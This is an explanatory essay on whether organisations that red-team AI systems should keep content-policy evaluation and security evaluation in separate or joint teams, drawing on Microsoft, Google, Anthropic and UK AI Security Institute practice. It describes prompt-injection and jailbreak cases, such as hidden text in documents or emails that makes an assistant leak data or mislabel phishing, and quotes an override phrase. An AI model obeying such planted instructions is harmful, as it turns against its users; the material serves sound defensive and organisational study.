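# Separating policy evaluation from security evaluation in organisations that test AI systems

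## What policy evaluation and security evaluation each judge

Testers at organisations that build, buy or inspect artificial intelligence (AI) systems make two kinds of judgement. In policy evaluation, they judge whether a system's outputs comply with its content policy, the written rules on what the system may produce, such as a ban on slurs or on instructions for making a nerve agent. In security evaluation, they test whether an attacker can make the system leak data, take unauthorised actions or otherwise cross a boundary that its owner or user has set. Much of the work in both is called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary.

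Whether the same people should make both judgements is an organisational question. An organisation can run two separate teams, run one joint team, or have everyone attack the system together and different people judge the results. Few authors explicitly argue for any of these arrangements, and much of the evidence comes from how particular organisations work. But who should judge depends partly on what is being judged, and the two kinds of failure are easier to confuse than one would expect from their definitions.

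### Four tasks in one exercise

A red-team exercise has four tasks. The first is to provoke a failure, by typing prompts, planting a document or running an attack program, and record it as a finding with the evidence. The second is to rule whether the finding is a breach of the content policy, a vulnerability (a weakness that lets an attacker cross a security boundary), both or neither. The third is to rate its severity. The fourth is to decide what to do about it, which may mean retraining the model, removing a permission, delaying a release or accepting the problem. A full ruling covers both the kind of finding and its severity, but people can get one right and the other wrong.

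In a small organisation one person may do all four jobs in an afternoon, so they look like a single task. Automated testing makes the divisions easier to see. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the three usual components as an attack model, the target under test, and a judge model. Provoking the target and ruling on its response are therefore separate jobs even when no human is involved. Someone else often decides what to do about the result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and the teams that own the products develop the fixes.

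Policy evaluation and security evaluation differ most in their tools for rating severity. Security evaluators have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, labels version 2 scores from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and scores of 7.0 or above High. Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why harmful content is harder to rate. A model's replies vary by chance, so a prompt that produced something vile once may not do so again. Testers seldom know why a prompt worked or which others would work too. And people can dispute what counts as harm until somebody writes a detailed policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional security flaws can usually be reproduced on demand and are straightforward to rate. This contrast is fair for an outdated video library but weaker for attacks that run through the language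 model itself, because their results also vary by chance.

### The words for attacks

A security evaluation starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities it lists include query access, which lets an attacker type to the system, and resource control, which lets an attacker alter a document or web page that the system will later read. An attacker with resource control may never type to the system.

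A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its policy forbids. The user is the attacker, and the target is the owner's restriction on outputs.

Prompt injection exploits the way developers build applications on language models. The developer writes instructions, the program adds untrusted text after them, and the model receives both as a single text. Vassilev and colleagues point out that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels, so text meant only as data can act as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instruction. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which includes an early example by Riley Goodside. Goodside instructed OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and write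 "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, not the user. The attacker places instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them against the user's interest. The user may only have asked for a summary of a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and on real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

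Writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, a vendor's blog post, notes that two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, the OWASP list for 2025 and MITRE ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues include jailbreaks in a taxonomy of attacks but give them a separate goal, "misuse enablement", alongside attacks on privacy, integrity and availability. This is sensible. A jailbreak defeats a restriction that the owner imposed, so it is partly a security tester's concern, but the restriction protects the content policy, and testers can tell whether the attack succeeded only by checking the output against that policy. A jailbreak that yields forbidden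 text and nothing else is therefore best treated as a policy breach, with a note on how the user obtained the text.

### A shop's assistant and four cases

Suppose a shop runs an AI assistant that answers customers, reads suppliers' documents, looks up orders and can send email. Its content policy forbids slurs and abuse. Its security boundaries are that only a customer and authorised staff may see that customer's order history, and that outsiders may not direct what the assistant sends. The four cases below use this example.

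| | No security boundary crossed | Security boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Content policy broken** | (A) A plain question draws a slur. | (C) Hidden text in a supplier's document makes the assistant send a customer an abusive email. |
| **Content policy kept** | (D) An ingenious prompt makes the assistant talk like a pirate. | (B) Hidden text in a supplier's document makes the assistant forward a customer's order history, in a politely worded email. |

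Case A has no attacker. A customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the answer contains a slur. A policy grader (a person or model that decides whether an output breaks the content policy) needs only the exchange and the rules to judge it. A security tester has nothing to add, because nobody gained access to anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is "probably worse" when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when somebody set out to extract it, so the absence of an attacker does not make the case mild.

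In case B, the text of the email would pass. The fault lies in who received it and who told the assistant to send it, and neither fact appears in the text. To find the fault, an evaluator has to see what the assistant read, what it did next and who had permission to see the order. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a scammer emails somebody whose assistant summarises incoming mail, and hidden text in the message makes the assistant output a malicious link. A sensible content policy might forbid disclosing personal data, in which case B would break the policy too. But a grader who saw only the email would still pass it, because the same message would be proper if sent to the customer herself.

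The email in Case C supports two findings: its abusive language breaks the policy, and the assistant followed a stranger's instructions in a supplier's document. Each problem needs a different fix. A filter for abusive language would stop this email, but the assistant could still follow instructions in the next supplier's document if they led to a polite email. Preventing the assistant from following instructions in documents would not stop the model from producing abuse when a customer asks an ordinary question.

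Case D is the most open to argument. It is based on an example in Willison (2023), *Prompt injection*, in which Willison fed a translation prompt an instruction to write like an eighteenth-century pirate. Instead of French, he got back "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security", which was enough to demonstrate a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. Read literally, that definition covers the pirate reply. D is in the grid's harmless corner because of the shop's threat model: the customer asked for a pirate and got one, the policy has no rule on dialect, and no one else saw the reply. If the same trick would also make the assistant open another customer's orders, the tester should demonstrate that and report the opened orders as the finding. When describing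 an attack, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish a "weakness" from its "impact", and D is a possible weakness with no meaningful impact so far.

### How the two judgements blur

A judgement becomes unclear when evaluators use the test for a policy breach in place of the test for a vulnerability, or the reverse. The four cases show three ways this can happen.

Someone may report a policy breach as a vulnerability. If the slur in case A goes into the security queue, engineers will look for an attacker, a boundary and something to patch, and find none of them. They may close the report as invalid, and the people who train the model or write the policy, who could have acted on it, may never hear of it.

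The opposite mistake is to dismiss a vulnerability because the text looks harmless, as a grader might with the courteous email in case B. This is probably the most dangerous confusion, because the output gives a reviewer no reason to look again. An automated judge that receives only the reply and the content policy cannot detect the vulnerability, however accurately it applies the policy.

People also mistake the cleverness of an attack for its severity. A tester spends two days on the prompt behind the pirate, while case A took ten seconds and anyone could have typed it. The quality of the attack interests a security tester, but the rating is meant to measure the harm done. If anything, a failure that needs no skill should be rated as more severe, because it will reach more people. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as methods that compute an optimal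 attack from the model's internals, and sometimes better. For example, one vision model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the testers overlaid the instructions on an image. The evidence is one company's account of its own operations rather than a controlled comparison, but it covers more than 100 products.

### How one name came to cover two jobs

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy's. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency extended the practice to computers in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified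 systems as an intruder would. In each case, the red side played an enemy with its own aims.

In 2018, the term "red team" still referred to security testing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who attack its systems and practices, and suggests extending such exercises to AI. Microsoft set up its AI red team in the same year to look for traditional vulnerabilities and for ways to fool classifiers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team concentrated on application security in 2021 and has since increasingly tested for harmful content while continuing its security work. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes some red teamers as searching for bugs and security risks and others as provoking systems into producing racist or sexist content.

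A public contest helped to establish the broad meaning of "red-teaming". In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a red-team competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The challenges ranged from making a model answer a maths problem wrongly to making it expose a fake credit card number. The organisers put these different kinds of failure under one heading. A US executive order that October did the same. Its definition, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), gives harmful or discriminatory outputs as examples of "flaws and vulnerabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group that searches for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls current usage of the term overly broad.

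The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined the term "red-teaming" soon after the contest. It objected that the term had come to mean prompt hacking, which resembles stress testing more than an intrusion and focuses more on safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) than on security (defence against malicious actors). Security threats include thieves copying a model or extracting data that it reaches through a plugin. CSET wanted a shared definition that covered both safety and security, but its proposal left open who should judge the results.

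Participants in a December 2024 workshop made little progress on defining AI red teaming. CSET (2025) reports that those from universities, government and companies generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods. Some red teamers and researchers dispute even this, arguing that the term now includes safety tests in which nobody plays an adversary. Case A would be such a test. The workshop's account also leaves open what it means to "break" a model and what counts as a failure or a vulnerability, whereas a cyber red team can usually answer these questions by pointing to the machine it got into.

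The ambiguity of the term "red teaming" matters most when an exercise finds nothing. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, as CSET stresses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading an absence of findings as low risk. Because the term covers both policy and security evaluation, a customer or regulator who hears that somebody red-teamed the shop's assistant also cannot tell which kind of evaluation took place. The testers may have spent a month on rude prompts without drawing a slur, and never have opened a supplier's document.

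## The case for separate teams

With separate teams, one group does the policy evaluation and another does the security evaluation, each with its own manager and its own view of what counts as a good week's work. This is one way to make sure that somebody reads the supplier's documents, because the task can go to people who have no other. The case for separation is that the two judgements apply different standards, the failures need different remedies, people get better at each kind of work by specialising, and in a joint team the more prestigious or more easily counted work may crowd out the rest. Some of these are reasons to employ different people, but others show only that two judgements are needed, and one person could make both.

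### Google's two red teams

Google has separate red teams for policy evaluation and security evaluation, and has described both in public. Its AI Red Team handles security. As Fabian and Rosenblatt explain in *How Google Does It* (2026), the team simulates attackers, from nation states and criminal groups to malicious insiders. An exercise starts with a threat model, and the team may then attack through prompts, poison the training data or try to steal the model. Sometimes Google's traditional red team first breaks into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack from there.

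The Content Adversarial Red Team, or CART, sits in Trust and Safety, the part of Google that deals with abuse of its products. Google's job notice *Manager, Content Adversarial Red Team* (2026) lists CART's remit as harmful content, harmful interactions (which the notice equates with agents, systems that take actions) and "neutrality issues". CART works alongside the people who write and enforce policy. In an earlier, undated notice, Google called CART a new team that would test using different personas, without a fixed script, to find "unknown unknowns". If Google ran the shop's assistant, presumably CART would handle the slur in case A and the AI Red Team would handle the leaked order history in case B.

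Knowledge of attacks passes between the two sides. Fabian and Rosenblatt list Trust and Safety's content abuse red teaming among the sources the AI Red Team uses to learn which attacks are feasible, along with threat intelligence and research from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google had already named content abuse red teaming as a source when it introduced the AI Red Team to the public. Royal Hansen, a Google vice-president interviewed by Venables (2023) in *The Prompt*, said that the AI Red Team had also worked with Trust and Safety to help prevent content abuse. Google has said less about how a finding passes from one team to the other. Case C, the abusive email that a supplier's hidden text triggered, would need both teams, and Google has not said publicly who would rule on it.

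They also mostly leave readers to infer why the teams are separate. Google has explained why attacks on AI need specialists as well as ordinary hackers, which is a reason to have an AI Red Team alongside the traditional one, but not why a different team, in a different division, looks for harmful content.

The nearest thing to a reason for separate teams is a distinction between two kinds of exercise. *AI red teaming tradecraft* (Brunner, Fabian and colleagues), a set of slides by Google staff for the DEF CON hacker conference, contrasts "adversarial testing" with "red teaming". Adversarial testing means individual attacks, usually aimed at specific policy violations such as toxic output. Red teaming plays out a whole attack by a defined adversary. The slides recommend both, together with classic red teaming, for products with a built-in model, but suggest that a classic red team may be enough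 for machine-learning APIs (interfaces through which other programs call a model). Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, draw the same distinction and want the engineers who build a product to do the adversarial testing.

This does imply different people, since engineers do one exercise and a red team does the other. But it describes CART badly. CART's testers improvise in persona and look for failures that nobody has listed, so they are not running narrow checks, and Google calls them a red team too. Perhaps Google keeps the teams apart because it thinks the standards or the skills differ. Or perhaps Trust and Safety already employed the people who knew the policies, so the content testing went to them. Hansen said that the lines between safety and security were blurring and that this required the two sides to collaborate, but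 he did not propose merging them.

### Interpreting a policy and checking a boundary

People can read the same content policy differently in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report that the AI company published with the model in July, describes, for example, a test of political even-handedness. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics, and a Claude model grades whether the replies to both sides have comparable depth and quality. Somebody had to decide what counts as comparable, and a person with other politics might have decided otherwise. Policies on self-harm are no easier to interpret. Opus 5 sometimes suggested less dangerous substitutes to people who hurt themselves, which Anthropic treats as a weakness while acknowledging that the practice is clinically contested.

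Security evaluators can usually check whether a system failed a test without judging the model's tone. If a shop has a list of who may see a customer's orders, they can check whether its assistant showed an order to anyone else. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection through a web browser, a program inside the test environment checks whether the attack succeeded.

An evaluator who has spent years with one standard may bring it to the other job. Fabian and Crisp describe an attack that a policy grader would probably miss. A webmail service asks a language model to label each message as phishing or legitimate, and a scammer adds a paragraph in white text, invisible to the reader, that tells the model to choose "legitimate". The model's entire output is then one inoffensive word. Security testers begin by asking who the attacker is, so they tend to miss problems that don't involve one. Brunner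 and colleagues sort threats into three levels, and the first, which includes bias and a model that threatens its user, has no attacker.

However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. Some policy breaches leave little to interpret. Anthropic's rules forbid ransomware attacks, for example. It tests whether a jailbreak can get Opus 5 to carry one out, and an automated check confirms whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Permissions also don't settle every security question. The shop's assistant has permission to send email, so in case B an evaluator also has to decide whose instructions it was following. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that attacks on AI increasingly consist of persuading a model to break its guardrails or act against the interest of the product or the user, and an access list doesn't specify what the user's interest is.

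At most, the argument supports separate rulings, not separate people. In many countries the same judge can hear a criminal case one day and a civil case the next, and apply a different standard of proof to each. Justifying separate staff would require evidence that evaluators cannot switch between standards in the same way, or that they do it badly under time pressure.

There is a strong case for ruling on policy and security separately, and Anthropic's figures illustrate it. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer product, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.34% of single harmful requests, slightly fewer than Opus 4.8's 97.46%. Over the same upgrade, the success rate of prompt injection through the browser fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, with the models' extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. A combined score for "red-team results" would have hidden the small decline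 behind the large improvement.

### Different remedies

If a model breaks the content policy, its developer can retrain it, filter its output or change its instructions. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic rewrote its consumer product's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation). It added instructions not to name methods of self-harm and to keep answers short where appropriate. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 69% of the time without a system prompt and 90% of the time in the consumer product. Both margins of error were about nine percentage points.

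The organisation can also decide that the policy is wrong and rewrite it. It can rarely resolve a security failure this way. For example, few shops would respond to a leak of order histories by making all order histories public.

A security failure more often calls for a change in design. The shop could stop the assistant from sending email after it has read an outside document, or require staff to approve each message. Neither fix requires the model to behave better. Fabian and Crisp report that ordinary controls, such as restricting access to systems and models, greatly reduce the risk of poisoned training data and of backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

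The remedies overlap most for the attacks that are hardest to classify. Fabian and Crisp group prompt attacks and content issues as problems that may need several layers of defence. Anthropic's protection against prompt injection blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. It includes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or actions into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's protection against forbidden content also relies on classifiers, so the same engineers might well build both protections.

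Even if the remedies differed completely, an organisation could wait until after the ruling to send each finding to the right repair team, whoever had found the problem. This triage requires a correct label, not a separate tester. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies the principle to reports from outsiders by covering technical vulnerabilities, such as misconfigured systems, and excluding adversarial testing of models and issues with their content. Brunner and colleagues advise red teams to identify the remediation teams at the start and to understand the people who will implement the fixes, which testers can do without belonging to the same team as those people.

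According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), one of Anthropic's evaluations also led to both kinds of remedy. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, testing showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic responded with new ways to detect misuse, an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts, and protections for users against prompt injection. Since one evaluation can lead to both kinds of remedy, the difference between them does little to justify hiring two sets of testers, though it is a good reason to record the two kinds of failure separately.

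### What specialists notice

Specialisation is a better reason to use different people, because testers cannot report a failure they do not recognise. When users described disordered eating, Opus 5 often calculated calorie totals and body mass index to persuade them that their situation was serious. This might look like conscientious help to a layperson, but Anthropic's reviewers marked it as a problem because experts on eating disorders advise against drawing attention to numbers. A security tester could have read the whole conversation and passed it, and so could many policy graders without expertise in eating disorders.

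Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes "policy vulnerability testing", in-depth tests of topics in the company's usage policy, carried out with outside experts. Anthropic worked with the charity Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. The post lists this work under Trust and Safety, separately from "frontier threats" red teaming, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI.

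The 2024 division in that list was by subject and the experts each subject needed, not between policy evaluation and security evaluation. A biological weapons specialist who tests whether Claude will help make such a weapon is testing what the model will do for its user, as Thorn was. Neither is testing whether an outsider can turn the model against its user.

By August 2025, Anthropic was presenting policy vulnerability testing as part of policy development. The results shaped the rules as well as training and detection. For example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue helped Anthropic see when Claude might give outdated information about the 2024 US election, and Anthropic added a banner that directed voters to better sources. This is a sensible use of experts, since the people best able to apply a rule to hard cases are often the ones who notice when it is bad.

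The Opus 5 system card shows how Anthropic divided the work in 2026. For long conversations on sensitive topics, its internal policy experts specify a simulated user's character, aims and tactics. A Claude model then plays the user, and Anthropic grades each conversation against a rubric written for that area of risk. Policy experts also read transcripts to find what the scores don't capture. The prompt-injection tests draw on different expertise. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks through trial and error and human insights. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, and the attack success rate is the share that work.

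The card's chapters are divided differently from the experts. One covers harmful content, wellbeing and bias. Another, on "agentic safety", contains the prompt-injection tests but also tests of whether the model refuses malicious requests from its own user, which is mostly a question of policy. A third contains tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, likewise puts harmlessness under one heading and both prompt injection and malicious requests under another. The cards are evidence of different tests and different specialists, but not of different departments. Anthropic said in 2025 that a single Safeguards team included experts in policy, enforcement, threat intelligence and engineering.

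The argument from specialisation supports hiring different people but gives little reason to group them in any particular way. An expert on elections and an expert on eating disorders have no more in common professionally than either has with a hacker, yet nobody suggests a separate team for each. In its notice for the head of CART, Google accepts experience in cybersecurity as well as in policy. Separate teams would help if specialists learned mainly from colleagues in their own field and became less skilled when working among others. That is as plausible for a hacker among policy analysts as for a policy analyst among hackers, but Google's and Anthropic's accounts do not test it.

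### Work that gets crowded out

The last argument is that a joint team may give too little time to policy evaluation. If the shop had one joint team of six, its head would report to the board every quarter. A nine-tenths cut in successful attacks would make a better report than a finding that the assistant is too wordy with distressed customers, although the wordiness may be the worse problem. A tester may also win more admiration for demonstrating a break-in than for reading 300 transcripts. The team would then neglect policy evaluation without anyone deciding to, because it would spend its spare afternoons on the work that its members and their managers find easier to admire.

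Separate rulings do not prevent security work from displacing policy evaluation, because policy problems that nobody looked for never receive a ruling. This risk is therefore the best of the four arguments for separate teams. Policy evaluators with their own budget and manager cannot be diverted to investigate an interesting new exploit.

This argument is conjecture, however, and it is not obvious which kind of work would lose out. Policy evaluation also produces percentages, such as Anthropic's harmless response rates, and testers can type rude prompts without any access to the system behind the model. In 2023, CSET complained that "red teaming" had come to mean prompt hacking, which suggests that security work was the side under pressure. Bullwinkel and colleagues' team at Microsoft continued its security work after it took on harmful content. Work that is hard to quantify can also survive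 in a company that reports many scores. Anthropic gives no score for long conversations about disordered eating, but it discusses in detail what its experts found in them.

The argument also falls slightly short of showing that a separate team is necessary. Policy evaluation needs protected time, and a joint team could provide that by reserving two of its six people, or two days a week, for each kind of work. Staff are harder to pull from a separate team for an urgent project, but the team is easier to abolish because it has its own line in the budget.

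### The UK institute's change of remit

A government can draw this boundary for an entire testing body. On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

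Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The technology news site eWeek called the change a significant departure, because the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. Both accounts may be right, since a body can announce a broad aim and then do narrower work.

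The institute's new boundary differs from the one between policy evaluation and security evaluation. For the institute, "security" refers to national security and crime, so the government sorted risks by subject and seriousness rather than by the kind of judgement they require. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent or produces an image of child abuse breaks a content policy, even if no outsider has crossed a security boundary. Both cases remain within the institute's remit, but the slur in case A would fall outside it.

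Still, the case bears on two of the arguments for separation. Testers most often have to interpret a contested standard when they test for bias, and Kyle's statement describes the excluded work as "deciding" what counts. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) attributed the exclusion to a focus on the most serious risks and to public expectations of an organisation like the institute. He did not say that ministers objected to a technical body making such rulings, though the word "deciding" could suggest it.

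The letter also shows that policy evaluation can be left without an institute of its own when it is separated from security evaluation. Kyle wrote that his department was addressing bias and free speech elsewhere, through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and through its work on AI assurance, which he described as ensuring safe and responsible adoption. He did not describe a second institute that tests advanced models for bias. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, the institute had tested the model's ability to attack computer networks and examined its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), but Anthropic had run the political bias tests itself.

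## The case for one joint team

Suppose the shop has separate teams. For a week, its policy testers type rude and leading messages to the assistant, and a filter on customers' messages stops nearly all of them. In the same week, its security testers hide instructions in suppliers' documents to try to obtain order histories, and the permissions prevent it. Both teams report good results. But nobody has tried putting the rude messages in a supplier's document, which the filter does not check, and that is how the abusive email in case C gets sent.

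In a joint team, the person who knows what abuse to ask for works beside the person who knows how to get round the filter. Swapping weekly reports would have been less effective, because neither team had a finding to pass on. The main advantage of a joint team is that it can find failures like this one, which take both kinds of knowledge to provoke. It may also improve each tester's habits, and it gives whoever owns the product a single list of problems.

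### Attackers and organisation charts

An attacker doesn't know or care which of the shop's teams looks after the filter and which looks after the documents. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to argue for joint testing. It notes that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and that an attacker goes for whichever part is weakest. Testers who attack only the model, or only the software around it, therefore don't imitate a real attacker.

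They add that parts which are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and that a secure system can have insecure parts if the right controls surround them. How serious a weakness is therefore depends on those controls. The shop has a serious problem if its assistant follows instructions in documents and can send email unsupervised, but the same weakness matters much less if staff approve every message. A tester who has access only to the model can't tell whether staff do, and so can't judge how serious the weakness is.

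Majumdar and colleagues also criticise AI red teamers for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems that contain them. They want red teams to work on two levels, the model and the whole project, from the decision to build it to its retirement. What testers learn on one level should change what they look for on the other. Some of the failures they have in mind don't involve a prompt. A red team that joined the shop's project at the start could have asked whether the assistant needed to send email.

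None of this applies to case A, which has no attacker. If attackers were the only reason to test jointly, the organisation could have someone else test ordinary use.

### Merging AI and cyber red teams

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. They see it as a specialised branch of a field that has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. They propose adding AI experts to cyber red teams, or security experts to AI red teams, and eventually merging the two communities.

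Their main evidence comes from an earlier systematic review of both kinds of red team. They compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming by which stages of an engagement each paper mentions. All the AI papers mention exploiting an AI component, but none mentions the pre-engagement stage (when testers and client agree what to test), scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers cover the stages better, but none describes exploiting an AI component.

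The gap is striking, but it is only in published work. A researcher who discovers a new jailbreak will publish it, but is unlikely to describe the meeting that settled the scope of the test. Some of the difference may also come from how the papers were sorted, since a reviewer would naturally file a paper about attacking a model under AI. Google's traditional and AI red teams already work together on some attacks, but this collaboration does not appear in these papers.

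Many of the recommendations would improve a red team whoever it reported to. Sinha and colleagues advise AI testers to write down a specific threat model and keep to it, and to base their picture of the attacker on intelligence about real attackers. They also recommend that testers and the system's owner agree on who will tell other affected companies about a flaw, and on rules of engagement, which set the scope and limits of the test and give the testers legal protection. They cite a method of extracting a model's training data. Its discoverers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this.

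Policy evaluation could benefit from the security habit of asking whether forbidden material is available through a web search. Critics complain that people who study jailbreaks chase small gains in attack success rate without asking this. A policy grader who checks an output against a rule has no reason to ask either, because the answer doesn't change whether the output breaks the rule, but it can change how much the breach matters.

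Cyber red teams would have to change as well. Because a model's replies vary, they would need to repeat their tests and look for rare failures. They would also need to report vulnerabilities that have no fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating these as classes and recording each instance separately. Security engineers have dealt with similar problems for years, including Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. They patch particular exploits where they can and add other defences around the rest.

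Sinha and colleagues also dispute an "alternative view", that AI and ordinary software differ in kind and that each needs red teams devoted to its own problems. Its proponents have proposed new centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They fear that a cybersecurity framework would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and ordinary software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities even if the systems differ in kind, because an adversary will take the easiest route through both.

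The reply is persuasive for case B, in which a weakness in the model and a permission to send email combine to leak an order history. It is less persuasive for failures without an adversary. Sinha and colleagues themselves observe that cyber red teams have traditionally worried about harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, whereas AI can also damage people's mental health. Red teams with little experience of that kind of harm may well misjudge it.

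Sinha and colleagues' proposal is also narrower than a merger of policy evaluation with security evaluation. It would unite people who know models with people who know networks. Google could adopt nearly all of it within its AI Red Team and traditional red team, and leave its content testers in Trust and Safety. For the harms that a content policy usually covers, Sinha and colleagues tell cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harms (those to mental health and social life), and chemists or virologists about a model's help with weapons. This advice applies only if the goals of the engagement include such risks. A merged team could therefore follow every recommendation and never talk to a distressed customer, if nobody had included such customers in the scope.

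### Bad habits on both sides

In *Security methods, safety goals*, Leal (2025), who runs automated attacks on chatbots and agents, gives an organisational reason for joining the two jobs. Leal thinks that organisations staff and measure a job according to its name. If they call adversarial testing "security", they will give it to a security department that counts prevented breaches and may ignore biased treatment or deceptive persuasion. If they call it "safety" and forget the attacker, they may produce impressive documents about a chatbot that fails against the first competent jailbreak.

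Leal's remedy is for whoever owns the testing to have both security expertise and a mandate to care about harm to people. Testers would use security methods and measure success by how much they reduce expected harm, whether from fraud, leaked data or harmful content. A common measure would help the shop decide whether to fix the slur or the leak first, but it would not make the two easier to compare, since somebody would still have to estimate the harm each causes.

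The piece is an opinion column that includes one experiment. Leal and colleagues set up 24 models as business chatbots with identical guardrails and attacked them with direct prompt injections. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from low single-digit percentages to well over 60%. This is good evidence that a policy team needs somebody who can attack models, but the experiment did not test whether that person should be a permanent colleague, a consultant or a member of another team.

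Majumdar and colleagues favour an even broader team. They want technical staff to look for vulnerabilities in the model, policy experts to identify conflicts with regulation, ethicists to raise problems with values, and domain specialists to judge real-world effects. They also dislike treating red teaming as a contest to collect clever exploits, and would rather the group ask what it did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in use. Policy experts would probably find it easier to contribute to that discussion.

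But this is a division of labour within a team. The ethicist and the engineer attend the same meetings and examine different things. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI, because models behave unpredictably and much depends on the people around them. They still recommend trying to apply those practices. Their evidence is mostly the history of red teaming and an analysis of how systems fail, and they do not compare joint teams with separate ones.

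### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft has the best-documented joint team. According to Ray's July 2024 article on Microsoft's news site, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the AI Red Team from cybersecurity experts in 2018. He later wrote in SC Media that its mandate was to make AI systems fail by "any means necessary". Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around the company who studied whether generative AI could cause harm, intended or not. Microsoft calls this field responsible AI. The groups decided they would be stronger together, and the red team began to look for both security failures and responsible AI harms.

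The team recruited accordingly. Ray reports that it included a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and that its members spoke 17 languages between them. They played characters ranging from a teenage prankster to a known adversary trying to steal data. Siva Kumar told Ray that he wanted a "one-stop-shop look" at a system's risks before it reached customers. However, the merger was looser than this suggests, as Ray still places Poursabzi in Aether, Microsoft's separate AI ethics group.

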